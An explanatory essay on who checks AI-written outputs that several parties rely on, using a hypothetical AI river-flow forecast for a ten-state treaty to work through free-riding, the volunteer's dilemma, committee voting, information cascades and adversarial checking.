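# When many parties rely on the same AI output, who checks it?

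## In what sense is checking an AI output a public good?

Parties making a joint decision often work from the same document, such as a forecast, a summary of evidence or a draft legal text. If the document contains an error, any party can find it, and the discovery protects all the others. Each therefore has a reason to leave the checking to someone else, and if they all do, the error goes into the decision. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and their usual examples are national defence, street lighting and clean air. It also applies to documents that AI systems write, which cost little to produce, read well whether or not they are correct, and can reach every party at once.

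Suppose ten states share a river and are negotiating a treaty to divide its water. All ten rely on one forecast of the river's flow over the next thirty years, which an AI system wrote from gauge records, climate projections and published hydrology. The treaty is a collective decision, one that binds or affects several parties. If the forecast is too high, the ten governments will promise each other water the river does not carry. A check, or verification, is work that takes time or money and establishes whether an output is correct. Here it would mean opening the records the forecast cites, rerunning the calculations, and perhaps paying a hydrologist to judge the climate assumptions.

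### What a check is worth, and to whom

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) presents a model of scientific publishing in which a reader can ignore a paper, trust it, or verify it and use it only if it is correct. Let ρ be the probability that the paper is correct, V the gain from using a correct paper, D the damage from using a wrong one, and c the cost of verifying. Ignoring the paper yields 0, trusting it yields ρV − (1 − ρ)D, and verifying it yields ρV − c. Verifying is therefore worth more than trusting whenever c is smaller than (1 − ρ)D, the expected damage from trusting the paper.

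Suppose the river forecast has a 90 percent chance of being right and a wrong forecast costs each state 50 million dollars. Relying on it unchecked then costs each state an average of 5 million. If a thorough check costs 8 million, no state gains by paying for it alone, although the ten together would avoid an expected loss of 50 million. If the check costs 2 million, each state would rather pay than let the forecast go unchecked, but would prefer that another state paid. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma.

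In both cases the check is a public good, because one party can use it without leaving less for the others, and nobody can easily keep the others from using it. Once the ten states know that the forecast is wrong, each can use that knowledge without taking anything from the others. Free-riding means sharing in a good while leaving others to produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two bad outcomes. Some members may produce the good while others free-ride, or nobody may produce it at all, so that there is a free-rider problem but no free-riding. For the treaty the second outcome is much worse, since ten governments then sign a text that none of them has examined. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the same reasoning to benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. One research group's use of a benchmark does not stop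 another from using it, so whoever pays to build a good one captures only part of its value, and too few get built.

The idea is older than AI. David Hume observed around 1740 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the work and expense to the others. Paul Samuelson defined public goods mathematically in 1954. Mancur Olson wrote the first book-length study, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), to challenge the common assumption that people who share an interest will act on it. Elinor Ostrom, who spent much of her career studying the exceptions, notes that the argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

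Olson's own position was more conditional than that label suggests. In *collective action*, a dictionary entry restating the argument, Olson (2008) points out that in a group of ten identical members, one who acts alone for the group gets a tenth of the benefit. With a million members, the share is a millionth. Small groups can still bargain their way to a result, and ten states may be few enough. Larger ones need what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. Where stakes differ, the member with the most to gain may do all the work while the rest do none, so a state whose farms all depend on the river might check the forecast for everyone.

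Whether a larger group always does worse is disputed. In *Paradox of Group Size*, Oliver and Marwell argue against Olson that larger groups also have more resources and more potential contributors. Their reply has some force for checking, because examining a forecast takes no more work when more states rely on it. Adding a twentieth state weakens every state's sense of responsibility, but that state may also be the one with a first-rate hydrological institute that can check the forecast.

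Legal scholars have applied the argument to information. Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, uses the economist Gordon Tullock's example of a judge who faces a hard legal question. The judge can answer quickly with little effort, but answering correctly takes a great deal of time and thought, and the benefit goes mostly to the public. Stephenson adds that when several officials share the research for one decision, each has a reason to shirk, which usually gets stronger as the group grows. People who want to look well informed are an exception, since a larger group gives them more colleagues to impress.

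### When a check reaches the other parties

The arithmetic for the river depends on all ten states learning whatever one state learns. That happens only if the checking state reports its result, the others believe it, and the report arrives before they sign.

A state that checks the output and keeps the result to itself produces a private good, and it may have a motive for doing so. For example, a delegation that knows the flow forecast is too high can ask for its share as a fixed volume, with priority in dry years, and let the others accept percentages of a river that will carry less water than they expect.

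People can also withhold evidence in good faith. *Information aggregation with costly reporting* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Stewart, 2018) models a group whose members all want the correct decision and each hold some private evidence about it. Reporting that evidence carries what economists call a disclosure cost, the cost to a party of presenting evidence it already has. The paper expresses this cost, c, as a fraction of the value of deciding correctly. When the group is large and its members all follow the same rule, only those with extreme evidence report it, and the expected number of reports stays bounded however large the group is. In one of the two possible states of the world, the group then decides wrongly with a probability of about c. If errors were any rarer, one more report would improve the decision by less than it cost, so the marginal member would stay silent. The group can therefore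 decide wrongly even when its members' combined evidence is nearly perfect.

A state that finds an error in a forecast can show it to the others, but a state that finds none has to ask them to trust that it checked carefully. Endorsements from further states may add less than they seem to. *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?* (List and Pettit, 2003) starts from Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority of independent judges, each more often right than wrong, becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. A judge who understands the theorem may copy the majority to improve their own record, but the copied vote adds no evidence. Anyone who counts the votes without knowing this will overestimate the support for the conclusion. If judges vote one after another, the first two or three votes can determine all the rest. Similarly, nine states may endorse a forecast that only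 one delegation has examined.

A correct finding that arrives after the treaty is signed helps only with renegotiation. But waiting for a check has a downside too, and Stephenson counts delay among the real drawbacks of research. The states that most want a treaty this year will press to sign before anyone has finished reading.

### Why one good check can be enough

Public goods differ in how individual efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses the walls of a city to illustrate three cases that the economist Jack Hirshleifer examined in 1983. Suppose two builders put in efforts x₁ and x₂. If the city has one wall and its strength depends on the builders' combined work, safety depends on total effort, x₁ + x₂. If attackers will come over the lowest point, safety depends on the weakest link, min(x₁, x₂). If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety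 depends on the best shot, max(x₁, x₂).

The river gives an example of each. Water quality depends on the total effort of all ten states, since every discharge adds to the pollution. A flood embankment is a weakest-link good if each state maintains its own stretch, because the water comes through wherever the bank is lowest. Finding an error in the forecast is close to a best-shot good, because if one state searches thoroughly and reports what it finds, cursory readings by the other nine add nothing. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, describe counter-terrorism the same way: if either the CIA or the FBI uncovers a plot, that solves the problem for both.

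Because one check is enough for everyone, each party may leave it to the others, and it may never happen. A state that doesn't check the flood forecast loses nothing if another state does, whereas a state that neglects its stretch of embankment floods along with its neighbours. In Varian's model, only the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost contributes to a best-shot good, even if another party could do so for less. A dry state with much to lose and no hydrologists may therefore end up doing, at great expense, a check that a wetter neighbour could have done cheaply.

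Experiments support this ranking. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's (1989) *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, players contributed in sequence under all three rules. As theory predicted, free-riding was least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods. The paper's starting premise is that people generally free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts. The theory alone therefore doesn't establish that nobody will read the forecast, but checking is a best-shot good, the type with the strongest temptation to free-ride.

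### Errors that a lookup exposes and errors that need judgement

How well the best-shot description fits depends on the error. Suppose the forecast contains a fabricated citation, to a 1987 survey of glacier runoff that does not exist. One competent person with access to a library catalogue is enough to expose it. The search takes minutes, and there is usually time for it. The other nine states can repeat the search themselves, so they need not trust the state that reports the error.

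Now suppose that the survey exists, but it measured runoff during an unusually wet decade and the forecast presents its figure as a long-run average. Anyone who looks up the survey will find the right title and the right number. To see the error, somebody has to read the survey, know that the decade was wet, and judge whether the difference matters for a thirty-year forecast. Competent hydrologists may disagree about whether it matters. If a state raises the error, the other delegations will also ask what that state stands to gain. A forecast whose references all exist may even look safer than it is, because it has passed the easy part of the check.

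Finding a judgement error can also require knowledge that no single party holds. Stephenson gives a numerical example in which two pieces of information are worth 10 units together but only 3 if a decision-maker has just one. Each piece costs 6 to acquire. One official responsible for both would have to spend 12 to gain 10, and so does nothing. Two officials responsible for one piece each will both do the work if each expects the other to, because 10 − 6 is more than the 3 either would get by staying idle. In the river case, one state might know the rainfall history and another how sensitive the forecast is to the runoff figure. Their efforts are then strategic complements, meaning that each party does more when the others do more. Efforts to check for a fabricated citation are strategic substitutes, because each party does less when the others do more. Stephenson expects substitutes to be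 more common, which seems right for most errors in a document, though perhaps not for those that are hardest to find.

### Two answers

So far the ten states have all wanted a correct forecast, but in a real negotiation their interests diverge. If upstream states take fixed volumes and downstream states get whatever remains, a forecast that is too high makes it look as if there is enough water for the upstream claims and leaves the downstream states short. The downstream delegations therefore have their own reason to look for overestimates and to announce any they find, since the finding does them little good until the others act on it. This is opponent checking, in which a party finds errors that would harm it and that a party with opposing interests relies on. Adversarial court procedure rests on much the same expectation. If that expectation holds, the free-rider problem largely disappears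 wherever the parties are opponents, although opponents also have reason to doubt each other's error reports.

The contrary answer is that opponents also fail to check the output, because there is too much of it and because they trust it as readily as everyone else. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that better AI alone will not let checking keep up, since people must apply any improvement in checking to one document at a time, while plausible documents multiply much more easily. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) goes further, arguing that the human capacity to verify is now what limits economic growth. *AI-Augmented Research* models attention as scarce only once checking has used up what readers have to spare. A downstream delegation with one hydrologist can examine one forecast, but not forty technical annexes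 in the same week, however strongly it opposes them. These are theoretical arguments about science and the wider economy, and they do not settle how much a motivated opponent would actually check.

Shared complacency is a drop in attention across all checkers at once, because each trusts the system or the other checkers. Opposed interests don't prevent it if both sides find the forecast equally convincing. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) notes that evaluating AI output can be mentally demanding, and that researchers know little about why and how ordinary users do it. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 descriptions on Reddit of people using AI for advice on their own legal affairs. A minority described checking the advice, for instance by comparing several models. Most didn't mention verification, though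 some of these people may have checked without saying so. But if many of them did act on unchecked advice, free-riding is a poor explanation, because most had no other party to leave the checking to.

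## How much checking happens when all parties want the same thing?

Suppose that all ten states on the river want an accurate forecast and none would gain from an error. A state would then fail to check only because it hoped another state would do it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes this situation as a game, which lets us calculate how much harm that hope does. A player who is sure that nobody else will volunteer does better to volunteer, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a player does better by holding back no matter what the others do.

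### How often nobody checks

Let n be the number of parties, q the probability that the output is wrong, L what each party loses if nobody catches the error, and c the cost of a check. A check always finds an error if there is one. A party that checks pays c. A party that doesn't check loses nothing if somebody else does, and otherwise expects to lose qL.

Now suppose that each party checks with the same probability p, independently of the others. From any one party's point of view, the chance that none of the other n − 1 checks is (1 − p)^(n−1), so leaving the work to them costs qL(1 − p)^(n−1) on average. If that were more than c, every party would check for certain, and if it were less, none would. The parties are content to leave the matter to chance only when the two costs are equal:

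c = qL(1 − p)^(n−1)

It follows that 1 − p = (c/qL)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody checks, (1 − p)^n, is (c/qL)^(n/(n−1)). Game theorists call this the symmetric mixed equilibrium. The parties don't have to choose at random for it to apply, since p can also represent each party's uncertainty about what the others will do.

In the river example, suppose a wrong forecast costs each state $100 million, a check costs $2 million, and the forecast is wrong one time in ten. Then the expected loss, qL, is $10 million, and c/qL is 0.2. A state on its own would always check, because a check costs less than the expected loss.

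| Parties | Chance that a given party checks | Chance that nobody checks | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.6% | just under 20% | 1.6 |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody checks rises toward c/qL, here 20 percent, but never exceeds it. Free-riding alone therefore weakens checking without ending it. Each member of a large group rarely checks, but there are more members, so the average number of checks hardly changes.

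In equilibrium, each state is indifferent between checking and waiting. Each expects to pay 2 million either way, so the ten together still expect to pay 20 million. About 3 million of that goes on checks, some of them duplicates, and the rest is the expected loss from errors that nobody caught. If the states could appoint one state to check, they would spend only 2 million and catch every error. The game has ten such equilibria, one for each state that might do the work, but states that cannot coordinate have no way to settle on one.

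### What happens when the AI gets better

Suppose a better AI system writes the forecast and gets it wrong 2 percent of the time instead of 10, while the stakes and the cost of a check stay the same. One would expect fewer errors to reach the treaty. The chance that an error gets through is q times the chance that nobody checks, which simplifies to

(c/L)^(n/(n−1)) × q^(−1/(n−1))

The exponent on q is negative, so this chance rises as q falls. With ten states, it rises from about 0.017 at q = 0.1 to 0.018 at q = 0.05 and 0.02 at q = 0.02. With two states, it rises fivefold over the same range, from 0.004 to 0.02. A more reliable forecast gives each state less reason to check, and the fall in checking outweighs the fall in errors.

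Once the error rate q drops below c/L, here 0.02, no state would check even if it knew that nobody else would. Every error then gets through, so further improvements in the AI do make the treaty safer. But q has to fall below 0.017 with ten states, or 0.004 with two, before fewer errors get through than did with the bad forecast and its occasional checks. The group as a whole still has good reason to check. At q = 0.02 the ten states together expect to lose 20 million dollars, ten times the price of a check, and a single check would be worth its price to the group until q fell to 0.002.

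Cheaper checks make it more likely that at least one state checks. If the cost of a check falls from 2 million to 1 million at the original error rate, the chance that none of the ten states checks drops from 17 percent to 8 percent.

### Unequal stakes, imperfect checks and talk

These figures assume that all parties have the same stakes, that a check never misses an error, and that the parties cannot talk to each other.

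When stakes are unequal, the state with more to lose checks less often in the mixed equilibrium. Suppose a wrong forecast would cost a dry state 200 million and a wet state 100 million. The dry state is indifferent between checking and not checking if the wet state checks 90 percent of the time, while the wet state is indifferent if the dry state checks 80 percent of the time. People don't seem to behave this way. In an experiment by Healy and Pate on unequal costs, reviewed in Kopányi-Peuker's *Yes, I'll do it* (2018), people volunteered less when it cost them more. In the mixed equilibrium, a player's own cost should not have that effect. Where stakes clearly differ, it is more plausible that the state with the most to lose always checks and the rest rely on it, as Olson expected.

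Suppose that a check finds an error only half the time and that different checkers miss errors independently. Each of the ten states then checks slightly more often, 19 percent of the time instead of 16, but an error survives 36 percent of the time instead of 17.

*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025) studies a more general case, in which voters search for a fact and share what they find. Searching longer raises the chance of success without guaranteeing it. Voters with more connections can learn from more people, but each of those people searches less. The net effect depends on how the chance of finding the answer in the next hour changes during the search. For some facts, such as how a politician voted, that chance keeps falling. Voters then lose little by searching less, and more connections leave them better informed. For others, such as whether the politician is corrupt,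 the chance rises because the early hours go on groundwork. Searching less then cuts out the most productive hours, and more connections leave voters worse informed. In the river forecast, the nonexistent glacier survey belongs with the first kind of fact, and the survey from an unusually wet decade with the second. If that is right, adding states to the treaty makes the fabricated citation easier to catch and the misleading figure harder to catch.

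Talking ought to solve the problem, because the parties can then agree on who checks. Even without an agreement, it helps if they can see what the others have done. Suppose the ten states decide in a fixed order, and each knows whether an earlier one has checked. The last state will check if nobody else has, since 2 million is less than 10 million. The other nine know this, so they wait. The check always happens, but only at the last moment, and a delay of a few days could make it useless. Experiments by Babcock and colleagues, which Kopányi-Peuker summarises, found a similar pattern. Groups of three had two minutes in which any member could pay for an investment that benefited all of them. Somebody paid in about 84 percent of the groups, and in two thirds of those cases the payment came in the very last moments. In the other 16 percent, nobody paid in time.

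The parties might also share the work. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) modifies the game so that the cost of volunteering falls exponentially with the number of volunteers. If the initial cost is low enough, a larger group can be more likely to produce the good. This model might describe checking a long report whose chapters several parties can divide, but it fits checking a single suspect figure less well.

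### What people do in experiments

The formula predicts that in larger groups, each member volunteers less often and the group is more likely to end up with no volunteer. The first prediction has fairly good support, but the second mostly fails.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Players volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, yet outcomes with no volunteer became rarer. A later statistical analysis of the same data, *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, estimates that players volunteered 67 percent of the time in pairs and 20 percent in groups of twelve. The equilibrium rates for these payoffs are 75 and 12 percent. In a group of twelve, volunteering at 20 percent instead of 12 reduces the chance of having no volunteer from about 22 percent to about 7.

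Goeree and colleagues explain this by adding noise to the equilibrium, so that players usually pick the better option but sometimes pick the worse one, especially when the two are almost equally good. Noise pulls the volunteering rate towards one half. Without noise, the predicted rate in a large group is close to zero, so most mistakes add volunteers. Players also differed from each other more than noise alone would explain, which suggests that some are more willing to volunteer, and a large group is more likely to include one of them.

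Kopányi-Peuker ran the largest of these experiments, in which 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia each made one decision in a group of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received 10 euros if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost either 5 euros or 8. At the lower cost, 31 percent volunteered in groups of three, almost exactly the equilibrium rate. In the larger groups, between 20 and 23 percent volunteered, although the equilibrium rate is 5 percent for groups of 15 and less than 1 percent for groups of 100. All 16 of the larger groups had a volunteer, although the chance of this in equilibrium was about a half for each group at the low cost and a fifth at the high cost. Most of those groups had 15 members, with only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost. Only 67 percent of the groups of three had a volunteer at the low cost, and 41 percent at the high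 cost.

These results give the prediction about better AI some support in small groups and none in large ones. A lower error rate raises the ratio c/qL, as does a higher cost of checking. Raising the cost from 5 euros to 8 raises the ratio from 0.5 to 0.8, the same change as if the AI's error rate fell by three eighths. In groups of three, the share with no volunteer rose from 33 to 59 percent. Even with the lower error rate, slightly more errors would then have got through than before, as the theory predicts. In the larger groups, the higher cost made no significant difference and somebody always volunteered.

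The results for large groups offer limited reassurance, because a participant volunteers by making one choice on a computer and can do that by mistake or on a whim. Nobody reruns a thirty-year river forecast on a whim. Mistakes in real checking are more likely to involve doing it badly or not finishing it, and then noise would not help larger groups.

### Committees that vote

In the volunteer's dilemma, a state that finds an error can show it to the others. But a careful reader often gains only a better-informed opinion, which counts as one vote. *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) models a committee of identical members who must each spend effort to gather information before they vote. Because each can free-ride on the others' research, they gather too little. A voting rule must therefore both combine what the members know and give them a reason to find something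 out.

A member's information affects the result only if that member's vote is decisive, and the voting rule determines how often that happens. In Stephenson's example, three voters consider a proposal that has an even chance of being better than the status quo, and two of them each judge it correctly 75 percent of the time. Under majority rule, the third voter decides the matter when the other two split, which happens 37.5 percent of the time. Under unanimity, the third vote counts only when the other two are both in favour, which happens 31.25 percent of the time, so the third voter has less reason to do research. The comparison reverses if the other two are each 95 percent accurate, because they then split only 9.5 percent of the time and are both in favour 45 percent of the time. This fits Persico's general result that near-unanimity can be the best rule only when each member's information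 is accurate enough.

A treaty that every state must sign requires unanimity, which seems likely to discourage checking if the forecast is hard to judge. But Stephenson adds that unanimity can have the opposite effect when members share what they find, because a treaty's supporters must then keep gathering evidence until they have convinced the most sceptical state, not just a majority.

Adding members has a similar drawback. Stephenson argues that a larger committee collects more opinions but worse ones, because each member does less research. He traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham and cites several modern treatments, including Mukhopadhaya's 2003 article on jury size and free-riding. Suppose three members study a forecast closely and are each right 80 percent of the time. A majority of them will be right about 90 percent of the time. If eleven members skim it and are each right 60 percent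 of the time, a majority will be right only about 75 percent of the time, and it would take nearly forty such members to match the three. Stephenson thinks the extra opinions often outweigh the loss of quality. Exceptions are most likely where a member must do a fixed amount of work before learning anything useful, which is roughly true of reading a technical annex.

Theorists disagree about how much a committee's size matters. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada conclude in *Appointed Learning for the Common Good* that a committee must be small to have the best chance of choosing correctly, even when it can pay its members. In other models, an oversized committee does only slightly worse than one of the right size. *Information Acquisition in Committees* shows that the best size can go up or down as members' information becomes more accurate.

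Groups can fail to check for reasons other than free-riding. Stephenson imagines three like-minded judges who have a 75 percent chance of deciding a case correctly after a quick look. A correct decision is worth 100 to each of them, and finding the right answer for certain takes effort equivalent to 40. A judge who does the work ends up with 60, less than the 75 she can expect from a quick look, so nobody does it. Yet if one of them did it, the three together would be 35 better off, even after subtracting the effort. Stephenson partly blames free-riding, but with these numbers a judge sitting alone would not do the work either. If the effort were equivalent to 20, a lone judge would do it, and a panel of three would face a true volunteer's dilemma. By the formula above, the panel would then leave the work undone about 72 percent of the time.

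List and Pettit consider a large committee that must award a job or a prize, where judging every candidate independently takes a lot of reading. Each member wants the committee to choose well but would like the others to do the reading. Unless a member expects to cast the deciding vote, doing the reading seems unnecessary if the others do it and wasted if they don't. This is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a volunteer's dilemma, because one diligent member is not enough to secure a good decision.

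Copying the majority is different, and List and Pettit point out that it partly limits itself. A member copies the others because they seem to have judged for themselves. A member who suspects that they are copying too has no reason to follow them and does better to examine the evidence.

### Parties that decide in turn

Such suspicion has to arise early, because copied votes soon look like strong evidence. Suppose ten states vote in turn on whether the forecast is sound. Each is right 60 percent of the time when it judges alone, and the forecast has a 50 percent chance of being sound before anyone votes. If all ten judge independently and vote yes, the probability that the forecast is sound rises to 98 percent. If only the first two judge independently and the other eight copy their yes votes, the record of votes is identical, but the probability is only 69 percent. Economists call such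 a run of copied decisions an information cascade.

Cheredina and Lukyanov (2025), in *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade*, ask what happens when parties in such a sequence can also pay for a test. Their example is firms deciding in turn whether to replace machines of the same design, but the model fits an AI forecast well. Each party forms a private impression of whether the forecast is faulty, may run a test, and then accepts or rejects it. If the forecast is faulty, the test proves it half the time, but the test can never prove that the forecast is sound. Later parties see whether each earlier party tested, what it found and what it decided.

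A party that already suspects a fault may intend to reject the forecast whatever the test result. It then gains nothing from testing, though the result could help every later party. In the model, a sponsor gives such parties a reason to test by paying a bounty for proof of a fault.

In the main example, the forecast is initially as likely to be sound as faulty, and each party's private impression is right 75 percent of the time. A correct decision is worth 1, a test costs 0.7 and the bounty is 2. Without tests, the first party to suspect a fault can start a cascade of rejections, and a sound forecast ends up rejected 4 times in 13. With tests, a sound forecast never ends up rejected, because suspicious parties keep testing it for the bounty and finding nothing, so confidence in it recovers.

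When parties can test a faulty forecast, somebody proves the fault about 86 percent of the time. But testing also raises the chance that the parties settle on accepting the faulty forecast, from about 8 percent to 14 percent. This can happen when the first party suspects a fault, tests the forecast and finds nothing. Without a test, it would have rejected the forecast, and all the others would have rightly done the same. Finding nothing lowers the probability of a fault from 75 percent to 60, so two parties with favourable impressions are now enough to make everyone after them accept. Averaged over sound and faulty forecasts, testing still reduces wrong outcomes from 19 percent to 7.

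A larger bounty doesn't always reduce both kinds of error. In a second example, private impressions are right two thirds of the time and a test costs 0.2. The parties wrongly accept a faulty forecast with probability 1/7 without tests, 2/9 with tests but no bounty, 1/9 with a bounty of 0.25, and 1/8 with a bounty of 0.5. The rise from 1/9 to 1/8 comes from cases where the parties had already agreed, correctly, to reject. With the larger bounty, someone still looks for proof, and after a run of failed tests the group occasionally switches to accepting. But raising the bounty from 0.25 to 0.5 also raises the chance of proof from 4/9 to 7/8 and ends wrong rejections of sound forecasts, so on average it is a clear improvement. Once the bounty exceeds 1, the probability of wrong acceptance falls to 1/16.

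The model assumes that nobody can hide a failed test. But a state that checks a forecast and finds nothing wrong may well not mention it, so the others would not know that anyone had looked.

How the sponsor pays also matters. Cheredina and Lukyanov consider a reward that shrinks as the fault becomes more widely expected. Scientific credit might work this way, since proving what everyone already believes earns little recognition. Parties who already agree that a forecast is faulty may then stop testing, so a mistaken agreement can last. In a further variant, tests sometimes report a fault that isn't there, and the sponsor pays for those reports too. If the forecast is faulty and the payoffs are those of the main example, the chance that the parties never stop testing is then more than one in four, however rare the false reports are.

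## Do opposing interests give someone a reason to check?

In Cheredina and Lukyanov's model, a sponsor pays for proof of a fault. When the parties have opposing interests, this payment may be unnecessary, because a party harmed by an error already gains by exposing it.

Suppose five of the ten states lie upstream and five downstream, and a mediator will divide the water according to the AI-written forecast. A forecast that is too high hurts the downstream states, as before. If it is too low, the upstream states accept less water than the river could have given them. The side that benefits from an error will keep quiet about it, so the error will become known only if the side it hurts checks the forecast.

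### When opponents bring out the truth

The classic analysis, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985), models parties who can hide what they know but cannot lie about it, because they communicate by producing evidence. In this model, a decision maker who understands the situation well may not need opposing parties. Suppose that only the upstream states know whether the river's flow is low, medium or high, and that they want the mediator to believe it is high. If it is high, they produce the gauge records, so a mediator who sees no records can rule out a high flow. If it is medium, they also produce the records, because otherwise the mediator might suspect a low flow. The mediator can therefore conclude that the flow is low if the states produce no records.

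To reason this way, the mediator must know what the upstream states want and that they hold the records. A mediator who takes silence to mean nothing to report will never learn of a low flow. Adding another upstream state won't help, since it would hide the same records. A downstream state, however, will produce them. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition between interested parties is not generally enough to inform an unsophisticated decision maker, but that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision maker can know less beforehand and be less shrewd.

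Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) state in *Competition in Persuasion* that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. If the mediator were about to act on a false belief, that party would produce its evidence, so no false belief can last. Lipman and Seppi (1995) find in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* that surprisingly little has to be provable when the decision maker knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict. This is encouraging for disputes such as the one over the unusually wet decade, where nobody can prove outright that the runoff figure is misleading.

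Opponents must also be able to examine each other's material. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies, each of which can reveal how well its own drug works. Each drug has a 20 percent chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25 percent of patients. If both do, each sells to 34 percent. But if only one does, it sells to 20 percent and its rival sells to 40, so neither reveals anything. If each company could test the other's drug, each would want to reveal how well the other's drug works, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium. A downstream state that can read the forecast but not the upstream gauge records behind it is like a company that can test only its own drug.

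A more serious limitation for AI output is that these results assume the parties don't have to pay for evidence. In Milgrom and Roberts's setting they already hold it, and in Gentzkow and Kamenica's they can generate it for free. The states on the river have to pay for a check before they have anything to disclose. Gentzkow and Kamenica acknowledge that when information is costly, competition can reduce the amount of information through "a classic public goods problem".

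### Why partisans may search harder than neutrals

The mediator could instead hire a neutral hydrologist to do the checking. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain in *Advocates* why two partisans may do the job better. In their model, the decision maker cannot observe how hard anyone works and can base pay only on the final decision.

In a simplified version, the forecast may contain errors in both directions, and looking for errors in one direction takes work worth 2 million dollars and succeeds one time in four. The mediator changes the allocation if errors are found in only one direction. Errors found in both directions cancel out, so the allocation stays the same, as it would if nobody had found anything. A hydrologist paid when nothing changes could collect the fee without working, so the mediator has to pay only for a change. One search brings about a change 25 percent of the time,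 and two searches do so only 37.5 percent of the time, because the second may find errors that cancel those found by the first. The bonus must therefore be at least 16 million dollars to make the second search worthwhile for the hydrologist, and the mediator then pays 6 million on average for work worth 4 million.

Now suppose the mediator hires two advocates and pays each only when the allocation moves in that advocate's favor. Neither risks undoing their own work. A bonus of about 10.7 million is enough for each, and since each wins three times in sixteen, the two together cost 4 million on average. If a search succeeds at least half the time, no bonus of this kind will get a neutral investigator to look in both directions, but the two advocates will still cover both. Kim (2014), in *Partisan Advocates*, extends the argument to contracts that also reward the information itself, and again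 finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents. The states on the river don't need a bonus, since they already stand to gain or lose water.

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1996) compares an arbitrator who investigates personally with one who hears the two sides and decides from what they present. Shin finds the second procedure, the adversarial one, strictly better even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties.

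Part of the reason is that a mediator can learn from silence. Suppose the forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, and a mediator who investigates has a 60 percent chance of finding out which. Otherwise the mediator guesses, and so is wrong in 20 percent of all cases. Under the adversarial procedure, the upstream states have an 80 percent chance of knowing the answer and the downstream states 40 percent, which also averages 60. If neither side speaks, the mediator should conclude that the forecast is too high, because the upstream states would probably have objected if it were too low. That conclusion is wrong only if the forecast is too low and the upstream states failed to notice, which happens 10 percent of the time.

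In this simple case, the advantage comes entirely from one side being better informed and the mediator knowing which side that is. If both sides had a 60 percent chance, the error rate would be 20 percent again. Better information for the downstream states has no effect until they are better informed than the upstream states, after which every improvement lowers the error rate. The 1997 version of *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* reports a general result of this kind, with increasing marginal returns to an interested party's information but not to the arbitrator's.

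### One against one, and five against five

As in the volunteer's dilemma example, a check costs 2 million, the forecast is wrong one time in ten, and an error costs each state it harms 100 million. But each error now harms only one of the two states, with equal probability, so each state has a 5 percent chance of being harmed.

With one state on each side, each expects to lose 0.05 × 100 = 5 million if it doesn't check, which is more than the 2 million a check costs. Neither can rely on the other to check, because the other wouldn't report an error in its own favour. Both therefore always check, and every error is revealed, whereas two states with the same interests would have missed 4 percent of errors. However, the opposing states duplicate the work, spending 4 million in total when a single check, honestly reported, would have cost 2 million.

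With five states on each side, a downstream state cannot rely on the upstream states, but it can rely on the other four downstream states, which would report the same errors. Opposing interests therefore prevent free-riding between the sides but not within each side. The five downstream states play their own volunteer's dilemma. The ratio of cost to expected loss is 2/5 = 0.4, so the chance that none of them checks is 0.4^(5/4), or about 0.32, compared with 0.17 for ten states that all want an accurate forecast.

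The table gives the chance that none of the states that would report an error checks for it. In the last column, each injured state loses 200 million.

| Number of states | All want accuracy | Two equal sides | Two equal sides, double stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 12% | 16% | 4% |
| 6 | 14% | 25% | 9% |
| 10 | 17% | 32% | 13% |

At the original stakes, opposition helps only when there is a single state on each side. Ten opposed states carry out about 2.0 checks on average, compared with 1.6 for ten aligned states, but half of the opposed states' checks are by states that would hide the error.

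Doubling the stakes reverses the ranking, and stakes are likely to be higher in a contest. If the $1 billion of damage shared by ten aligned states falls on only five, each loses $200 million instead of $100 million. With these figures, opposition does better than common interest among ten states once an error costs each injured state more than about $167 million. Stakes can rise even when the total damage is small, because an error that moves water from one side to the other may leave the river basin no poorer overall while giving each state a lot to gain or lose.

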